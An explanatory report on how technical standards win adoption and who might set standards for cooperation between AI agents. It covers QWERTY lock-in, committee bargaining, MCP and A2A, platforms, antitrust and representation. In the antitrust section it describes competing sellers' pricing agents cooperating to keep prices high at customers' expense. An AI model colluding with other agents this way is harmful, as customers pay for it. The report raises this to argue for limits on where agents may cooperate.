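The same developers can produce opposite results if they choose in a different order. Suppose four favor standard A and four favor standard B. If all four that favor one standard choose first, all eight adopt it. If the two groups alternate, each standard gets four adopters.

Stronger preferences for a protocol make it more likely to win but don't guarantee it. If developers that favor B valued it at 9 instead of 10, A would lock in at a lead of 3, while B would still need a lead of 4. A would then start with a 4/7, or 57%, chance of locking in.

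The market can also lock in the worse standard. Suppose every developer values standard A at 10 and standard B at 7, plus 1 for each earlier adopter of A or 2 for each earlier adopter of B. The first developer adopts A, and so does every later developer. Ten developers get a total value of 145, although B would have given them 160. Each makes the best choice available at the time, because B is worth only 7 to the first developer to adopt it.

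A subsidy could change the outcome, but the payment needed rises as A's lead grows. In the original example, just over 1 is enough to bring developers that favor B back to it when A leads by 4, but the payment has to exceed 17 when A leads by 20.

Lock-in is not inevitable. Arthur (1983) points out in the earlier working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of adoption level off. If other adopters could add at most 2 to a standard's value, no lead would outweigh a developer's preference of 3 for its rival. A cooperation standard may behave like this if a developer needs only a few major partners to use it. But developers in this model consider only past adoptions, and the 1989 paper adds that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse.

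### The contest between typewriter keyboards

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys to make jams less common. The gun maker Remington took over production in 1873 and made the final changes to the layout.

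QWERTY's early lead was small. Remington's QWERTY machine cost $125, and its typewriter business was close to bankruptcy in 1878. The United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and annual production reached only 1,200 in 1881. Rivals soon sold machines that avoided the jamming problem. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet the industry was moving rapidly towards QWERTY by the mid-1890s, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rival machines began to offer it as an option.

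David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was designed for Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted machines that typists could already use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had. Putting a different keyboard on a machine was becoming cheaper while retraining typists was becoming more expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. In David's view, the industry standardized too early and on the wrong system.

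The main evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system comes from a rival keyboard layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. David reports that its users held most of the world's typing speed records. He also cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which found that faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They retold their case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), which describes serious flaws in a Navy study that favored the Dvorak keyboard. In that study, 14 typists trained on the Dvorak keyboard for 83 hours and improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists received more QWERTY training and improved by 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's gain from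 the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak also owned the patent on the keyboard and, according to a later researcher, conducted the experiment himself.

That researcher, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the US government. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on a Dvorak keyboard. They then improved more slowly than ten equally skilled typists who received further QWERTY training. The Library of Congress (2023) dates the trial to 1956 and says that officials decided within months to keep QWERTY.

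Other studies found small differences between the keyboards. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, eight experienced typists entered common letter pairs 4.0% faster on the Dvorak layout than on the standard one. If that gain carried over to ordinary typing, a typist would need about 2,500 hours of typing to make up for 100 hours of retraining.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute that QWERTY won by luck. They found newspaper reports of frequent typing contests in 1888 and 1889, including fast typing on other keyboards. Kay (2013) likewise concludes in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient solutions to the problems of their time.

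The history of QWERTY fits Arthur's account of how a small lead can grow, but it doesn't show that the world lost much by choosing that layout. It does show why the best standard for a new market may not be worth switching to later. A layout that is 4% faster would be the better choice if everyone were starting from scratch, but an experienced typist might sensibly stay with QWERTY.

### Committees and markets

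Developers can also choose a standard by negotiation. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee, whose members talk before they commit, with a market, where each company can commit without warning. In their model, the committee is slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and it does better overall even after accounting for the delay.

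The joint project from earlier illustrates the tradeoff. Plan A pays the two companies 4 and 2, plan B pays them 2 and 4, and each gets 1 if they choose different plans. Each round of delay reduces the payoffs by 10%.

- In the market, each company can commit to its favorite plan or wait. If only one commits, the other follows. If both commit in the same round, they are stuck with the mismatch.
- In the committee, each company can insist on its favorite plan or give way. They agree as soon as at least one gives way, and toss a coin if both do.

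If the companies behave alike, each commits in the market with probability 69% per round, and gives way in the committee with probability 10%.

| | Market | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the same plan | 47% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| Expected payoff of each company | 1.92 | 2.10 |

The committee does better, but the companies lose much of the gain by holding out. An immediate coin toss would give each company 3. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* finds that an immediate random choice can beat a contest of endurance, though the contest can favor better proposals when only their sponsors know how good they are. A neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both methods.

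Farrell and Saloner also studied a mixed system, in which committee members can stop negotiating and commit to a standard on their own. The mixed system does better than a committee without that option. A company that plans to ship its own scheme therefore doesn't necessarily undermine a standards committee, and may help end a deadlock.

Standards committees can be very slow. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) cites a 1990 survey in which people who worked on standards called delay a major problem, and evidence that delays at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, increased as the internet became commercial. This supports the argument for agreeing on a cooperation standard early, before companies have built products around rival designs. The drawback of standardizing early is that companies have little reason to contribute technology before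 they see a way to profit from it.

### Tactics and converters

Companies competing for a market try to win early adopters and convince everyone else that they will win, an account Farrell and Simcoe attribute to Besen and Farrell (1994). Low prices and heavy marketing help attract early adopters. A company that falls behind can make its new product work with its older ones, or bundle the new standard with something people already want, as Sony did by putting a Blu-ray player in its PlayStation console during the contest with HD-DVD.

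Announcing a product can influence which standard wins before the product exists. The announcement of the DIVX video format temporarily slowed the adoption of DVDs, probably because buyers feared choosing the losing format. Consumers also seem to have delayed buying 56K modems while two incompatible designs competed. The contest ended in a compromise that used parts of both. An AI company could likewise slow the adoption of a rival's cooperation standard by promising a better one.

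Converters let each side keep its own system without agreeing on a common design in advance. The side that benefits usually pays for the converter, but the other side may try to block it. For example, Atari built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo games, and Nintendo used its intellectual property rights to stop it.

Users can also adopt several systems at once, as shops do when they accept several brands of payment card. Farrell and Simcoe note that this preserves variety, but that a single standard or a dedicated converter becomes more efficient as the cost of adopting each system rises.

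### Agent protocols since 2024

Protocols for connecting AI agents have gone through a similar but much faster contest. Anthropic released MCP, which connects AI applications to tools and data, in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support the following month. The largest AI companies avoided a long contest over MCP by using a rival's design instead of promoting their own.

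Protocols for communication between agents were more divided at first. IBM introduced its Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025, and Google announced A2A in April with more than 50 partners. The two protocols served much the same purpose, and in August 2025 IBM's project merged into A2A and its developers stopped working on their own protocol.

Payment standards remained divided for longer. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with more than 60 organizations, and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The two overlap only partly, because AP2 covers authorization and the Agentic Commerce Protocol covers checkout.

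The adoption figures measure different things. In December 2025, Anthropic counted over 10,000 active public MCP servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of the main software kits. Automated systems can download the same kit many times, so the download count is much larger than the number of developers. A2A's partner list counts companies that expressed support, but they may not have built anything. API Evangelist used a much stricter measure, counting organizations with a readable Agent Card, and found ten.

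None of these figures measures how often agents from different companies complete a task together. They are also weak evidence of demand for a cooperation standard, since these protocols don't set the terms of a deal.

### Where the comparison with AI cooperation breaks down

Cooperation schemes share the basic network effect, so expectations and early leads are likely to matter for them too. But a software agent can support several schemes much more easily than a typist can learn several keyboards. In Arthur's example, if A has four adopters and B has none, a developer that favors B gets 11 from adopting A alone. If it could support both and use whichever suited each partner, it would get 14 minus the cost of supporting the second standard. It would therefore support B as well if that cost was below 3, and A's lead would no longer drive B out.

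Updating software can also be much cheaper than retraining people. If a scheme is a few lines of code, a developer can replace it in a day, but one that a neural network learned in training may cost far more to replace. Even when updating costs nothing, a developer that switches alone loses its existing partners, so developers still have to agree on when to switch.

The larger difference is that a cooperation scheme also determines how the parties divide the gains. A phone company doesn't usually earn less because a caller and the person answering use the same network. But in the B/S example, the first developer may refuse to support S even if doing so were free, because it earns more if its partner has to use B.

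A converter can't remove this conflict, because translating a demand for B into another message format doesn't turn it into an agreement to use S. The developers would have to bargain again over whose terms the converter should apply.

More adopters don't always make a cooperation scheme more valuable. If a scheme has a flaw that cheats can exploit, a larger network gives them more victims and a stronger reason to look for the flaw. Suppose each honest adopter adds 1 to the scheme's value, as in Arthur's example, and each cheat subtracts 4. The scheme then loses value as it grows if more than one in five new adopters is a cheat.

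## Who could set the standard

Five kinds of organization could set a cooperation standard: the leading AI developers acting together, open-source foundations, standards bodies, governments, and the platforms where agents meet. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Candidate | Reach | Technical competence | Neutrality | Speed | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | The most capable systems | High | Low | Fast if they agree | Only over their own systems |
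| Open-source foundations | Anyone who adopts the code | High | Moderate, since companies fund them | Fast | Little |
| Standards bodies | Worldwide | High for formats, unproven for bargaining | Fairly high | Slow | None, unless laws or contracts require the standard |
| Governments | Their own territory | Uneven | Low between countries | Slow for laws, faster for guidance | High |
| Platforms | Their own users | High | Low if they profit from the deals | Fast | High, because they can refuse access |

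Enforcement matters most in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even an organization with no power over developers could set the standard for choices that largely enforce themselves, such as the plan for the joint project.

### Government work on agents

The United States has a program specifically for agent standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology released on February 17, 2026, describes three pillars:

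- helping industry develop agent standards, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies
- supporting open-source agent protocols that communities develop and maintain
- research on agent security and identity

NIST is concerned that the market will fragment and adoption will be slow if agents can't work reliably with one another and with outside systems. It invited comments on agent security until March 9 and on a paper about agent identity and authorization until April 2. It also planned listening sessions on barriers to adoption, starting in April.

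Its later posts have continued to cover identity. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth (2026) discussed the design of systems that manage those identities in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of agents. The NIST center that runs the initiative helped write it under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House had ordered federal agencies on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*

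None of this work covers rules of cooperation. Two agents could prove their identities, exchange messages without error, and still deadlock because one insists on scheme B and the other on scheme S. The incident practices wouldn't cover that failure either, because they define an incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Agents that deadlock while following their instructions don't meet that definition.

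NIST's work could still support a cooperation standard, since an agent needs to know whom it is dealing with before it can rely on a commitment. But the announcement describes the initiative as "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which may make developers in other countries doubt its neutrality.

The European Union can give a voluntary standard legal weight. Under its AI Act, companies that follow an officially recognized European standard are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on subjects such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. None of these subjects covers how two companies' agents should divide a gain, but lawmakers could use the same mechanism for a standard that did.

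China has concentrated on safety and on international institutions. In July 2025 the government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would promote cooperation on AI between countries, not cooperation between AI systems. The government also supported more standards work through existing international bodies. In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a second version of a framework that lists AI risks and countermeasures.

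Several governments' AI institutes also work together on testing. In July 2025 they published a joint exercise on how to evaluate agents for problems such as data leaks and fraud. They could extend such exercises to pairs of agents from different developers.

Governments may be most useful as hosts for those tests. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists US government resources that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and secure computing environments. It adds that leading developers already work with NIST's center on evaluations before release. Rival laboratories that won't show each other unreleased systems might let a government laboratory test those systems together and report only which pairs failed.

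### The leading developers acting together

The largest US developers already make joint commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable but its measures could later become part of laws or regulations.

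President Trump then set up a task force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Under the plan, the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

An industry self-regulatory organization could be powerful. FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, can fine or expel its members under government supervision. A similar organization for AI developers could require its members' agents to pass compatibility tests. It would first have to add cooperation to its agenda, and its rules wouldn't bind developers in other countries.

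The developers know their systems best, but they also have the most to gain from choosing the terms. A lasting forum would make compromise easier because it handles many issues at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests the Partnership on AI, IEEE or ISO as possible forums, and notes that combining issues helps the parties make side payments and trade concessions. For example, two companies with two joint projects could follow plan A in one and plan B in the other, so that each would average 3 per project without a coin toss.

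Developers could also avoid the need for a standard by building one joint system. The Center considers this safer, because one system doesn't have to bargain with itself, but expects it to cost more to run than an agreement on compatible features. The Center found no real case in which organizations had merged their systems to solve a coordination problem.

A supplier could also set the standard without any agreement. The Center imagines a company whose bargaining module performs so well that every developer installs it. The systems would then be compatible, but that company would have chosen how they divide the gains.

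### Foundations and standards bodies

Open-source foundations already host the main agent protocols. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up within the Linux Foundation. The fund's board controls the budget, membership and the choice of new projects, while each project makes its own technical decisions. This prevents the board from rewriting a protocol to suit a sponsor, but it gives the project's maintainers a lot of influence.

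A foundation can control who uses its project's name, though it can't force anyone to use its code. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation, lets companies call a product "Certified Kubernetes" only if it passes a set of tests. A foundation could do the same for a cooperation standard. Other developers would then know that a certified agent had passed the tests, but not whether it would behave the same way in use.

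Older standards bodies work more openly or more formally:

- **The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF)** lets anyone participate and decides by rough consensus instead of formal votes. A working group formed in 2025 is developing a way for bots to identify themselves to websites with cryptographic signatures.
- **The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C)** hosts a community group, also started in 2025, on protocols that let agents find, identify and work with one another. Such groups can publish proposals, but these are not official W3C standards.
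- **ISO and the IEC** write international standards through national members. Their joint AI committee published a standard in 2023 for how organizations manage AI. ISO says that a standard usually takes about three years, whereas MCP went from its release to adoption by Anthropic's main rivals in about five months.

The closest precedent for rules of cooperation is the work of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, which began in 1996 and joined the engineering association IEEE in 2005. One of its standards covers a negotiation in which an agent asks others for proposals, they make offers or decline, and the first agent accepts or rejects each offer. The standard fixes the order and meaning of the messages, but each agent decides what to offer and accept, so the agents in the B/S example could follow it perfectly and still fail to agree.

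### How power decides which standard wins

All of these bodies may have to choose among several efficient standards, each better for a different party. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that countries negotiating over communications mostly agreed that they needed common rules but fought over which efficient rules to adopt. Power settled these disputes in three ways, which also apply to the B/S example.

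- **Deciding who takes part.** If a committee has three developers in the first position and one in the second, a majority vote selects B.
- **Setting the rules of play.** A developer that gets to commit first obtains its preferred scheme.
- **Changing the payoffs.** Suppose the second developer rents computing from the first, which threatens to charge it 3 more unless it adopts B. The second developer now does better with B whatever the first does. It adopts B, and the first never has to carry out the threat.

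One of Krasner's cases was the radio spectrum, where allocating frequencies to whoever used them first favored rich countries. Developing countries had little technology, but each had a vote in the International Telecommunication Union, and they used those votes to win some protection for later users. The voting rule therefore changed who gained, and small AI developers would similarly do better with one vote each than with votes weighted by sales.

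Büthe and Mattli (2011), in *The New Global Rulers*, found that market size and technical skill weren't enough to give a company influence over an international standard if it got involved after others had written the first draft. They studied ISO and the IEC, where each country has one national member. European countries typically have a single national standards organization that passes information to companies early and combines their views. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organizations, so its companies often hear about proposals later and struggle to present a common position. Surveys of companies supported this account.

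The pattern reversed in financial reporting, where the US system was a better fit for the international body. An AI developer's influence may therefore depend on which body takes up the work. The first pillar of NIST's initiative looks like an attempt to improve the US position, but agent protocols have mostly been developed in foundations, where US companies are already strong.

### Platforms as mediators

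A platform can influence which agents meet on it and on what terms. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that a mediator should act before the agents interact, when the principals are choosing how to design them. They use a message-format game to show how three remedies would work.

**Restrictions** are the simplest option. If the platform accepts only structured messages, the parties can't use mismatched protocols, and they get 3 and 5. This works only if the platform can control access, and some platforms already try to. In November 2025, for example, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser agent from shopping on Amazon for users.

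In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, each party chooses between a strong and a cheap model, and the second party can also use a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position. Both choose cheap models, the second party uses the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Banning the tool raises the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party's payoff falls slightly, to 3.85, while the first's rises to 4.62. The second party therefore has a reason to oppose the ban or move to a platform without one.

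**Payments** can work even if nobody receives them. If the platform promises a bonus of 8 to a party that uses free-form language when the other does not, that party would get 6 instead of −2.

| | Second party uses free-form language | Second party uses a fixed structure |
|---|---|---|
| First party uses free-form language | 5, 3 | 6, −2 |
| First party uses a fixed structure | −2, 6 | 3, 5 |

Free-form language is now better for each party whatever the other does. Both therefore use it, so their formats match and the platform pays nothing. The parties also can't profit by staging a mismatch and sharing the bonus, because their total would be 4 instead of 8.

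The bonus must exceed 7 to persuade the second party and 5 to persuade the first. The platform must be able to observe both formats, have the money, and convince the parties that it would pay. The platform could also promise the same bonus for structured messages, which would give the second party 5 instead of 3, so whoever designs the payment decides who gains more.

**A public coin toss** avoids that choice. The platform recommends free-form language on heads and the fixed structure on tails. A party that expects the other to follow the recommendation gets at least 3 by following it too, and −2 by ignoring it. Each party's expected payoff is 4, and the total remains 8.

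This remedy requires the least power, since the platform needs neither money nor control over access. It does need a random source that both parties trust, and agents that support both formats. If the parties will build only one format, a single toss must decide the format permanently, and the loser, who gets 3 from every deal, may then demand another toss.

A platform can also offer discounts that apply only if both parties follow its recommendations. Using data on bargaining between older models, Madmon and Tennenholtz calculated that such a scheme could raise the parties' combined payoff by about 29.6%. The expected discounts would cost about 10% of the original combined payoff. The platform would need to set prices and see which model each party uses.

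Platforms can also influence which protocol agents choose by publishing how many already use it. In the H/L game, H is worth choosing only if more than 60% of partners use it. If a platform could see that 70% of its agents use H, publishing that figure would give newcomers a reason to choose H too. The platform could also mislead them, so someone outside it should be able to check the figure.

Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that markets sometimes correct themselves and that a badly designed intervention can do harm. Mediation can also hurt people outside the game, such as the maker of a banned tool. They suggest including those people in the model or requiring that no party end up worse off. A platform that earns a commission on each deal has little reason to accept such limits voluntarily.

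Each platform also reaches only its own users. If one requires scheme B and another requires S, a developer that works with both platforms has to support both schemes. Platforms could adopt a common standard instead, as the major card networks did for payment security in 2006. They founded a joint council to maintain the standard, while each network remained responsible for enforcing it and could exclude those who ignored it.

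### Antitrust limits on agreements between competitors

Rival developers who write a standard together may face claims under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers.

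AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). At one stage in 2026, senators had secured a narrower exemption in the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Hanley and Rao call the companies' request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*).

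Developers may not need an antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One proposed a standard-setting organization.

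Another expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. One such case reached the Supreme Court in 1988. Makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit, which lost 394 to 390. The Court held that the steel conduit maker being sued was not immune from antitrust liability.

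Good intentions aren't a complete defense either. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. One of the Chamber's experts reads that decision as arguably preventing courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

These disputes are mostly about slowing development, which limits what customers can buy. A standard for message formats, version numbers or conformance tests should raise fewer concerns, because it helps rival products work together. A standard that sets how buyers' and sellers' agents divide the gains is riskier, since it affects prices.

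The greatest danger is that agents might cooperate against customers. Suppose two competing sellers' pricing agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, where "cooperate" means keeping prices high. FairBot would raise each seller's payoff from 1 to 3, and customers would pay higher prices. FairBot can't distinguish this from harmless cooperation because the payoff table leaves out the customers. A standard therefore has to restrict where agents may use it, for example by excluding price-setting between competitors.

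Under European guidelines, a standards agreement normally raises no competition concerns if everyone affected can participate, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access is on fair terms. The voluntary compliance condition limits how far developers can enforce a standard among themselves, so if a game needs enforcement to prevent cheating, a government may have to provide it.

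### Representing users and smaller developers

Smaller developers can be shut out even when nobody breaks the law. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in August 2026 the US government agreed on a voluntary framework with the major AI companies but kept the text private, which smaller laboratories disliked. A cooperation standard can't be kept private, because a developer has to read a scheme before it can build a compatible one.

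Publishing the final text isn't enough if large companies wrote every draft. NIST's requests for comments and listening sessions let outsiders speak but not vote. The IETF is open to anyone, but following its work takes time that a small company may not have. The EU addresses this problem by funding organizations that represent consumers and small businesses in European standards work, although these organizations don't vote on the final standards.

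Voting rules can help too. The American National Standards Institute limits any one interest group to a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. A nine-member committee might then have three AI developers, three businesses that deploy agents and three consumer representatives. If approval takes six votes, the developers can't pass a standard alone, but developers and businesses together can still outvote consumers. Requiring a majority within each group would prevent that but cause more deadlocks.

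Even consumer representatives may overlook some users. In the earlier example with 100 users, scheme B gives 80 of them 5 each and the other 20 nothing, while S gives everyone 2. A representative who follows the majority or the average would choose B, just as the developer would. A committee can see the problem only if it gets separate test results for each group of users. If the payoffs are in dollars, the committee could then adopt B and require a transfer of $0.50 from each of the 80. Those 80 would each keep $4.50, and the other 20 would each get $2, the same as under S.
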